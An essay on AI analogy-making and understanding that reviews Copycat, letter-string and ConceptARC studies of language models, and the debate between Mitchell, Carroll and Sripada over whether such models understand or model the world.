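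Copycat has a network of several dozen concepts, including the letters of the alphabet, "leftmost", "successor", "group", "same" and "opposite". Links join related concepts, and the links are shorter between more closely related ones. A concept becomes active when the program finds an example of it, and it passes some activation to the concepts linked to it. Its activation fades if the program finds no more examples.

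The program holds the puzzle in a workspace, where small pieces of code called codelets gradually build a description of the strings. One codelet might check whether two neighbouring letters are in alphabetical order, and another might propose that a letter in one string corresponds to a letter in the other. Hundreds of codelets run during a puzzle, one at a time, and many propose incompatible structures that have to compete.

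The program picks the next codelet by lottery, with more urgent ones more likely to win. A number called the temperature controls how random this is. It is high when the workspace is a mess and falls as the structures there begin to fit together. In outline, the chance of picking option $i$, with urgency $u_i$, is

$$P(i) = \frac{u_i^{\,k}}{\sum_j u_j^{\,k}}$$

where $k$ rises as the temperature falls. If one option is twice as urgent as another, it is twice as likely to win at $k = 1$, but 32 times as likely at $k = 5$. The program therefore explores widely at first and commits itself once it has a promising interpretation.

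On the pqrs puzzle, a run typically goes like this:

1. Codelets look at letters more or less at random. One finds that q follows p and builds a bond between them.
2. The bond activates "successor" in the network, which releases more codelets that look for successors. Soon abc and pqrs are both groups that run up the alphabet.
3. Other codelets compare abc with abd and propose rules. "Replace the rightmost letter by its successor" usually beats "replace c by d", because the program favours deeper concepts such as "successor" over particular letters.
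4. A codelet links the c in abc to the s in pqrs, since both are rightmost. The temperature falls, and the program applies the rule to get pqrt.

Because of the lottery, another run may end with pqrd.

The "slippage" in the dissertation's title matters for harder puzzles, such as what xyz should become. Copycat's alphabet doesn't start again after z, so z has no successor and the usual rule fails. The temperature jumps and the program tries other interpretations. It often answers xyd. Occasionally it links the a of abc to the z of xyz, because they are the first and last letters of the alphabet. Then "rightmost" slips to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor", giving wyz, which many people find elegant once they see it.

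Copycat is a detailed proposal for how a mind might pick one rule out of infinitely many. But Hofstadter and Mitchell supplied its concepts by hand, it doesn't learn new ones, and it handles only strings of letters. Mitchell told Carroll that she was working on how to apply its ideas more broadly, and that AI researchers had not looked much at analogy.

### GPT-3 and the altered alphabets

Three years after the episode, a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, did well on these puzzles without a hand-built concept of a successor. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested it in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, without training it on the task. Their letter-string problems used six kinds of change, such as adding the next letter or sorting a jumbled string. In harder versions, the second string differed in kind from the first, so a solver might have to take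 a change made to abcd and apply it to iijjkkll or to the words "cold cool warm".

GPT-3 did better overall than 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs, and it tended to fail on the same kinds of problem. It also beat 40 students on digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers with one entry to work out, although the best student got every one right. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the study with Mixtral, a model that anyone can download, and confirmed the digit-matrix findings.

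One objection was that GPT-3's training text included the ordinary alphabet and probably many puzzles about it. Wu, Qiu and colleagues had proposed a way to check for this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), using counterfactual tasks, which change the rules of a familiar test so that remembered answers no longer help. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where each column carries at nine. The four models they tested beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did worse than on the normal ones, which suggests a mixture of general skill and habits tied to the usual rules.

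Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, applied the idea to letter strings by shuffling the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, did so more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the alphabet with a made-up sequence of symbols, and always showed the solver the new order. They gave 14 problems each to 136 people recruited online, and gave the same kinds of problem to three OpenAI models.

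Across all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. Because these averages include the normal alphabet, measuring the effect of the change requires comparing scores between alphabets. People's scores hardly changed, while the models' scores fell when letters changed places and fell sharply again with symbols.

People's wrong answers were also more likely to follow some other valid rule. About 39% did, compared with 22% for GPT-4 and 6% for GPT-3. Lewis and Mitchell kept Webb's definition of a correct answer, so a person who chose "replace the last letter by e" was marked wrong. If anything, the scores therefore understate people's ability.

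The study also weakened the original result by showing that whether GPT-3 had reached "human level" depended partly on which humans took the test. On Webb's problems with the normal alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell's volunteers did better than the UCLA students had, and better on average than the models.

### Was it only counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the altered alphabets tested something besides analogy. To solve these problems, a model has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. One of their problems uses Hodel and West's alphabet, which starts x y l k w b f z t and has q a h v g m in places 13 to 18.

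If q a h v changes to q a h m, what does k w b f change to? Only the last letter changes, from v, the 16th letter of this alphabet, to m, the 18th, so the rule is to move the last letter forward two places. The second string ends in f, the 7th letter, which becomes t, the 9th, so the answer is k w b t. Someone can see this easy analogy and still get the answer wrong by miscounting.

They gave the problems to GPT-4 with and without the ability to write and run code. It got 21.7% right without code and 58.3% (70 of 120) right with it. The score with code was statistically indistinguishable from the scores of 196 people. Without being told to use code or that positions mattered, the model wrote a few lines to look up each letter's position and worked out the rule from those numbers. It scored almost the same on a second, newly shuffled alphabet, so it had not simply seen the published problems.

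On one type of problem, which involved skipping a letter when extending a sequence, GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong. It used code to measure the gap between letters only in the one it got right. The journal version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), added a control in which the same system was told not to run code, and its score dropped back to 22.5%.

Lewis and Mitchell had anticipated part of this objection. They asked the models for the next or previous letter in each altered alphabet, and GPT-4 was almost always right. But finding the distance between two letters is harder than taking one step from a given letter, and GPT-4 managed it only 10.8% of the time when Webb and colleagues tested it. The reply largely succeeds on letter strings, because GPT-4 could find the abstract rule once a computer did the counting, although people can count along an alphabet without one.

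It doesn't explain what happened next. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, went on to the digit matrices. Webb and colleagues had always left the bottom-right entry blank. Lewis and Mitchell put the blank somewhere else, and in a separate test they replaced the digits with symbols. With 301 people taking part, the scores were:

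| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Moving the blank requires no extra counting, and GPT-4 could say where the blank was in nine out of nine checks. Yet it lost about 33 percentage points on a change that didn't hurt people at all. A likely reason is that a blank in the last position turns the puzzle into continuing a text, which is what language models learn to do in training. The symbols count against a simple story about memorised digits, since they made almost no difference. (Lewis and Mitchell left out the puzzles with rising or falling numbers here, because symbols have no natural order.)

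The same study gave letter strings to 263 people, who also struggled with the harder kinds. When the second string differed from the first in one way, such as being in reverse order, people averaged 36%, GPT-3 33% and GPT-4 27%. With three such differences, people and models alike did badly. So people had a clear advantage in letter strings only on the easiest problems.

All these models are now several generations old, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained to reason at length before answering. A later paper, *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025), looks for the mechanism inside language models and describes three stages. Early parts of the network turn words into abstract variables according to how the words relate to each other, middle parts continue the pattern of variables, and late parts turn the predicted variable back into a word. In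 a pattern like "cup, dog, cup", the third item would count as "same as the first" whatever the word was. If that is right, some trained networks come to represent a simple form of sameness without anyone building it in.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Mitchell's group ran a parallel set of tests with pictures, based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The original puzzles mix many ideas, and some are difficult even for people. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev and colleagues, 2023) introduced an easier set, with 30 tests for each of 16 concepts, including "inside and outside", "top and bottom" and "same and different". A solver who has grasped a concept should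 be able to solve most of its variations.

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) describes tests meant to be fairer to the models. GPT-4 got the grids as text, with fuller instructions and a solved example. GPT-4V, which accepts images, got the simplest puzzles as pictures. Both still did much worse than people.

That gap soon closed, at least for grids written as text. In 2024 a contest offered $600,000 for a program that solved 85% of a hidden set of ARC puzzles, and the best entry reached about 54%. Shortly afterwards a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before it answers, scored 76% on a similar set, and 88% when given more time to reason. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set.

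In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, examined whether such scores reflected humanlike abstract reasoning. They gave all 480 ConceptARC tests to o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the grids were presented as text, o3 scored 77%, Gemini 66% and Claude 60%. People, who saw the grids as pictures, scored 73% on their first try.

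The researchers then read the models' rules. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and delete the first two. This rule fits every example, but the colour numbers are arbitrary codes, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the solver has to find the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the least common numbers and pick the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

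These are real examples of Carroll's infinitely many rules. When o3 could also run code, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was also about 27% for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because about a fifth of people's rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. The comparison is also unfair because nobody has checked whether people would use the same shortcuts if they saw numbers instead of colours. Still, a rule that depends on colour codes would fail if somebody renumbered the colours, and you can't tell that from the score alone.

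With pictures, by contrast, the scores made the models look less capable than they were, because the models often grasped the rule but failed to draw the answer. Even with code, o3 produced the right grid only 29% of the time, but it stated the intended rule 40% of the time. For Gemini, the figures were 6% and 24%. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) has since introduced a benchmark that tests each rule in five ways, instead of only asking for the finished grid.

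Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, changed its tests for a related reason. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that even carefully designed fixed puzzles can lose their value as developers train models on data aimed at them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the new version replaces them with interactive environments, where the solver has to explore and work out the goal. Its designers planned to score how efficiently a solver learns, so that they could compare how many actions people and machines need. In March 2026 they described it as the only general test of this kind that AI had not yet largely solved.

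### Same and different in 2026

The most recent evidence on sameness itself comes from Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, which appeared in November. They wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts and used it to make 100 puzzles per concept. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. They tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems.

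The best model overall, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It scored 83% on puzzles about the centre of something but only 36% on "same and different", a concept on which no model scored above 44%. Scores on ordering and counting were also low. All three concepts require the solver to compare objects with each other, rather than just find where they are.

A score of 44% contradicts the blanket claim that neural networks can't handle sameness, since a model gets credit only if every cell of the grid is correct. The puzzles are also much harder than saying whether two shapes match. But the models were unreliable. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23%, though the same rule applied to all ten. Some puzzles may have been unclear despite the researchers' checks, but for 69% of them at least one model solved all ten grids, so unclear puzzles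 can't explain most of the failures.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a much smaller network from scratch on the three examples from each puzzle, and it got 18% of the test grids right. With 24 examples of each puzzle, it got 77%, more than any of the language models, which had seen only three. At least for that network, much of the difficulty was learning a rule from so few examples.

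## Whether language models understand: Mitchell and Carroll from 2023 to 2026

A model can solve a grid puzzle by using a rule about colour codes, but few people would say it understood the puzzle. Researchers disagree about whether language models understand anything. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022, published in a journal in 2023), by Mitchell and her Santa Fe Institute colleague David Krakauer, sets out both sides. It cites a 2022 survey in which 480 language-processing researchers answered whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". 51% said yes and 49% said no. The question was about what is possible in principle, so answering yes didn't mean believing that the models of 2022 understood anything.

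Researchers who credited the models with understanding pointed to their fluent conversation and their scores on language comprehension tests, where the largest models often matched or beat people. Scores kept rising as models grew, so some concluded that size and data would be enough. Their opponents replied that a model trained on text learns the form of language but not its meaning. For example, it can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle. People are also easily fooled into thinking a machine understands them. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, felt that it did.

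Mitchell and Krakauer used an example to show that test scores can't settle whether language models understand. In one benchmark, test-takers read an argument, such as a case for letting felons vote, and choose which of two statements is consistent with it. BERT, an early language model from Google, did nearly as well as people. Then a research group noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the right answer. When researchers altered the questions to remove these clues, BERT did little better than guessing.

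Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding rests on concepts, meaning compact mental models of cause and effect. They compare the growth of understanding to the path from Ptolemy, who predicted the planets' positions with circles upon circles, to Newton, who explained their motion by gravity. Language models might build such concepts out of text. If they don't, they might still do everything that understanding does with correlations on a scale no person could manage, and it would be odd to keep calling those correlations shortcuts. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that this could count as a different kind of understanding, suited to problems with huge amounts of recorded data, while human understanding would suit problems with little data and clear causes.

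Allowing for different kinds of understanding is a sensible way out of a yes-or-no argument, but it postpones the harder task of defining understanding and testing for it. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer offer neither a definition nor a test. Without those, almost any successful machine could count as having its own kind of understanding.

### The pan, the primes and the doughnut-shaped chessboard

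Carroll took a firmer line in episode 258, a solo episode released on 27 November 2023. He recalled his interview with Mitchell, and his show notes listed two of her works, one on whether language models can reason and one comparing GPT-4 with people on grid puzzles. His main claim was that language models do not model the world, meaning they have no internal representation of how things are and behave that they can use to predict and reason.

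Carroll argued mostly from how developers train the models. They reward a model for producing plausible text and never teach it to represent the world. It might have formed a world model anyway, because that was the best way to produce plausible text. Carroll said this would be "remarkable", but he saw no evidence for it. He didn't count human-sounding answers as evidence, because the models are trained to sound human.

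He was right about human-sounding answers. But training rewards anything that improves the predictions, and a system can continue a story about a hot pan more easily if it keeps track of whether the pan has cooled. That is some reason to expect a world model to form. One listener added that people can study black holes and quantum mechanics even though evolution never selected them for their grasp of either.

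Carroll also set a very high standard when he said that statements such as "gravity attracts" should exist somewhere in the network as special centres of knowledge. Nobody expects to find sentences like that in a brain. In a question-and-answer episode, Carroll (2025) gave a looser description of the model a baby forms, as a causal map of what happens if the baby does this or that. This is a better standard, and most of his 2023 tests fit it.

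In the simplest test, Carroll asked ChatGPT whether he would hurt himself by picking up a cast-iron skillet with his bare hands if he had used it yesterday to bake a pizza at 500 degrees Fahrenheit. The pan would have had a day to cool, but ChatGPT warned of severe burns. Carroll attributed the mistake to the words around "yesterday", which usually appear in warnings about hot pans.

He then asked GPT-4 whether, if he multiplied two integers, the chance of getting a prime number would increase as the numbers grew larger. GPT-4 answered that a prime was very unlikely and became even less likely with larger numbers. Carroll marked this wrong, because the product of two whole numbers above 1 is never prime. But he had forgotten to exclude 1, as he admitted, and that matters more than he thought. Suppose someone draws both numbers at random from 1 to $N$. The product is prime only if one number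 is 1 and the other is prime. If $\pi(N)$ is the number of primes up to $N$, then $2\pi(N)$ of the $N^2$ possible pairs work, and the chance is

$$P = \frac{2\pi(N)}{N^2}$$

There are 4 primes up to 10 and 25 up to 100, so the chance falls from 8% for $N = 10$ to 0.5% for $N = 100$. GPT-4's "decreases" was a defensible answer to the question as Carroll asked it. Its mistake was in the summary, where it wrote that two integers greater than 1 "almost always" have a composite (non-prime) product. The product is always composite, as GPT-4 had correctly written earlier in the same answer.

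Carroll's favourite test was about chess on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Opposite edges of the board join, so a piece that leaves at the top comes back at the bottom. He asked GPT-4 whether White or Black would generally win. The white king starts on e1 and the black king on e8, at opposite ends of the same column. On a torus those squares touch, so White, who moves first, can take the black king at once. GPT-4 wrote at length about new strategies and said White might keep some advantage from moving first.

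Listeners correctly objected that White loses, because the rules of chess don't let a player capture a king and White starts the game in checkmate. The black queen on d8, bishop on f8 and knight on g8 all attack e1 across the joined edge. The white king's only moves are to capture the queen or the bishop, and the black king guards both. Another listener called the starting position illegal, since both kings are in check. So the question Carroll thought "very, very easy" has three defensible answers. All three depend on noticing that the two back rows touch, and nothing in the answer he read out suggests that GPT-4 had noticed this.

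Carroll put a handful of questions to models that are now three years old, and he said that none of it was definitive. Correct answers from today's models wouldn't prove much either, because his questions have been on the web since 2023 along with their answers.

He also argued that language models have no feelings. Hunger, pain and boredom signal to an organism that something needs fixing, and he thought human intelligence exists to serve that kind of self-regulation. ChatGPT doesn't get annoyed if he opens it and types nothing, whereas his students would if he stood in front of them in silence. This is a real difference, but it has more to do with motivation than with whether a system understands that pans cool down.

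Carroll was impressed by how easy it had turned out to be for language models to sound human without thinking like a person. He thought this might be because people are simpler than they suppose, or because they are complex but run on autopilot most of the time.

### Clever Hans and the six principles

Mitchell has been less sure than Carroll was. In a discussion with Narayanan at Princeton in March 2025, she said that "thinking" and "reasoning" were not scientific terms, and she doubted that it was meaningful to ask whether AI systems really think. But she did say that they lacked awareness of their own knowledge and memory of their own experiences. She said "I don't know" about when a machine crosses the line into actually understanding.

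By July 2026 she had a more practical approach. She told Quanta Magazine that a philosopher visiting her institute had distinguished 25 types of understanding, and that she wasn't sure any single one was real understanding. Her group was studying how a system can have one type without another. For example, a chatbot can write a beautiful, coherent short story but then often fail in weird ways when asked about it. She suggested that deep understanding might simply be understanding in many of these ways at once. This approach partly answers the complaint about the 2022 paper, because researchers can test the different abilities separately.

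Mitchell has complained since the 2019 episode that researchers chase benchmark scores without explaining them. She repeated the complaint on 4 December 2025 in a keynote at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, titled *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"* (Mitchell, 2025). In her write-up, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she said she was baffled by how little curiosity many AI researchers seem to have about what produces the scores they report. She wants them to adopt the methods of psychologists who study babies and animals. These psychologists can't ask their subjects how they think, so they have spent a century learning to design experiments that rule out other explanations.

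Mitchell's favourite cautionary example is Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s who answered sums by tapping his hoof. An official study in 1904 found his abilities genuine, since he could perform without his trainer. But the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face or the questioner didn't know the answer. People's faces changed slightly when he reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw the change. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine about a similar case in AI. A system did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers, and could still answer when researchers left out the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave clues to the answers.

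She offers six principles, each with examples:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that seems to be smiling happily is terrified.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments. In a 2007 study, babies preferred a puppet that helped another one up a hill to a puppet that pushed it down. Other researchers noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the preference disappeared.
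3. Vary the test. Mitchell's example is her own work with altered alphabets.
4. Be curious about mechanisms. Many young children can count before they know that the numbers stand for quantities, and psychologists have invented experiments that reveal the difference.
5. Distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance on a particular task. Babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know it still exists. Later psychologists argued that they do know, but may forget to search or be unable to coordinate the movements.
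6. Analyse failures and publish negative results. GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. This is a trace of its training in predicting text.

The puppet dispute continued after the bouncing was discovered. The original team published new experiments to defend its finding in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell admires this kind of argument and thinks AI has too little of it, partly because conference reviewers dismiss replications as lacking novelty.

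Performance on a test can overstate or understate competence. A student who has memorised a textbook solution can answer correctly without being competent, and Beger and colleagues found something similar in models that solved grid puzzles with unintended rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the opposite example of a model that can't answer in the format a test requires but still assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. Comparisons with people can also be unfair, because people often get instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither. One wrong answer about a skillet therefore can't show that a model knows nothing about how pans behave.

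### Jagged intelligence

Mitchell brought these points together for general readers in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026. The journal chose the title. In her newsletter note *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"*, she said she had proposed "The Nature of AI's Intelligence". "Jagged" means that AI systems do very well on some problems but fail at others that look just as easy. For instance, they have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can make mistakes in primary-school arithmetic.

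In one of her examples, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, since the smaller ones still count, but a solver who thinks every number matters will subtract the five and get 185. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this added.

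Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that a network trained to predict text is "learning a world model". Mitchell grants that language contains an enormous amount of information about the world, but she thinks the strange errors show that whatever world models these systems have, "those internal models are not like ours". Her claim is more careful than Carroll's in 2023, because it allows that the systems may have some kind of world model.

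Strange errors show that a system differs from people without showing that it lacks intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. A system could have a lot of that ability and still make mistakes that almost no person would make.

Mitchell's explanation for the jaggedness is less convincing. She again argues that human-like intelligence needs a body, and adds that people have curiosity and a stake in what happens to them. But a model could get the kiwi problem wrong because it learned from textbook problems, where nearly every number is needed for the answer. Schoolchildren pick up the same habit of using every number, even though they have bodies. The essay gives no human scores on the altered problems.

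Its examples of failure also come from systems built between 2018 and 2025. Mitchell has complained that people dismiss negative results because AI is improving so fast, and she's right that they can't refute a study of current models by predicting that later ones will do better. But researchers would have to test current models to know whether they still fail where older ones did.

She also finds it helpful to think of language models as a cultural technology, like a library or the printing press, rather than as individual minds that people might give IQ tests or fall in love with. In a May 2025 review of Christopher Summerfield's book on AI, she wrote that it would be strange to say the Library of Congress "knows" more than any human alive. The comparison is a good corrective when chatbots say "I", but unlike a library, language models now combine material from different sources to prove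 new theorems.

### Sripada's cognitive cousins

On 10 August 2026, in episode 363, Carroll interviewed Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan. Carroll asked whether language models had rediscovered the way people think or had found an alien way to sound human. Sripada argued that the models are "cognitive cousins" of humans.

Carroll began with the mistakes that had impressed him most, including language models' well-known inability to count the Rs in "strawberry". Sripada replied that models receive text in chunks, usually words or parts of words, and rarely deal with single letters. Carroll then asked whether someone who wants to get their car washed, and is 500 feet from a car wash, should drive there or walk. He said models always answer "walk", which would leave the car behind. Sripada admitted that he had been about to say the same.

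Sripada's first kind of evidence was that models share quirks psychologists documented in people decades ago. Given a list of words, both people and models do better with the first and last words than with those in the middle. Both also have trouble with "The horse raced past the barn fell", which means that the horse that was raced past the barn fell. This second example is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any system that has learned from English text will assign a low probability to "fell" as the next word, whether or not it reads as people do.

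His own laboratory's experiment is better evidence, because the researchers also looked inside the network. It adapts the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. The researchers told Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, that a crayon was red and had it complete the sentence "so you say the crayon is". They then added a rule that swapped red and blue, so that the rule conflicted with the habitual answer. They found separate pathways for the habit and the rule. Making the rule very long weakened its influence, much as it would for a person. Nobody had designed the model to have this conflict, which Sripada compares to the one between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking in people.

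He illustrated slow thinking with a puzzle he credited to Mitchell: if Julia has two sisters, how many sisters does her brother Martin have? The answer is three, because Julia is also his sister. A model that answers immediately will probably say two, but one that can write out its reasoning first can get it right.

Sripada also described an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which a model continued a rhyme about seeing a carrot and having to "grab it". The model had chosen the last word of the next line, "rabbit", before it began writing the line. This shows that a system that writes one word at a time can plan ahead, though planning a rhyme is very different from picturing a chessboard. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she hoped this kind of research would reveal what models can and can't do, but didn't think anyone had quite worked out how to do it yet.

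Another of Sripada's comparisons was with production systems, a standard way for psychologists to model the mind. A production system has a working memory and a large set of rules of the form "if the memory contains this, do that". Today's language models are transformers, networks that keep a running list of numbers for each word and amend it at every layer. If $x_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$, then in simplified form

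$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f(x_\ell)$$

so the old contents persist and the layer adds something that depends on them. In one part of $f$, called attention, the network compares a "query" from the current word with a "key" from each earlier word. The better they match, the more of that earlier word's "value" it adds. Sripada reads this as a rule with a sliding scale: to the extent that the key matches the query, add the value.

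This resemblance doesn't show that the models think like people. Engineers chose this layered design, as Sripada acknowledged, so the models didn't discover it. And production systems can carry out any computation, as the logician Emil Post showed, so two systems can share this format but follow completely different rules.

Sripada's evidence from brain scans has a similar problem. Researchers can use a model's internal activity to predict people's brain activity better than chance, and larger models tend to give better predictions. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that models built very differently from human minds can also match human behaviour very closely and partly match brain activity. It recommends testing whether a model still behaves like a person under human constraints, such as limited memory.

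A model needs 1,000 to 3,000 times as many words as a child to become fluent, which Sripada called "an embarrassment" for his own position. Mitchell had also pointed out this gap at Princeton. Sripada answered that a mind can end up with the same contents as ours even if it acquired them differently. The neuroscientist Dan Yamins and the philosopher Rosa Cao offer one possible explanation, which is that the harder a problem is, the fewer ways there are to solve it. If they are right, a text predictor might develop something like a human world model for that reason, whereas Carroll saw no reason in 2023 why it would.

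Carroll had said then that he was willing to change his mind, and to some extent he did. In his introduction to the episode, he said he found Sripada "very persuasive" and that the conversation had "shifted my credences in important ways". He added that he would shift back if the evidence went the other way. He thought Sripada had made a strong case that models have rediscovered human ways of thinking "at least in an important set of ways", but said this did not make them conscious or morally responsible. They didn't discuss the skillet or the chessboard. When consciousness came up later, Carroll still thought it plausible that a living brain's metabolism could be very important for it.
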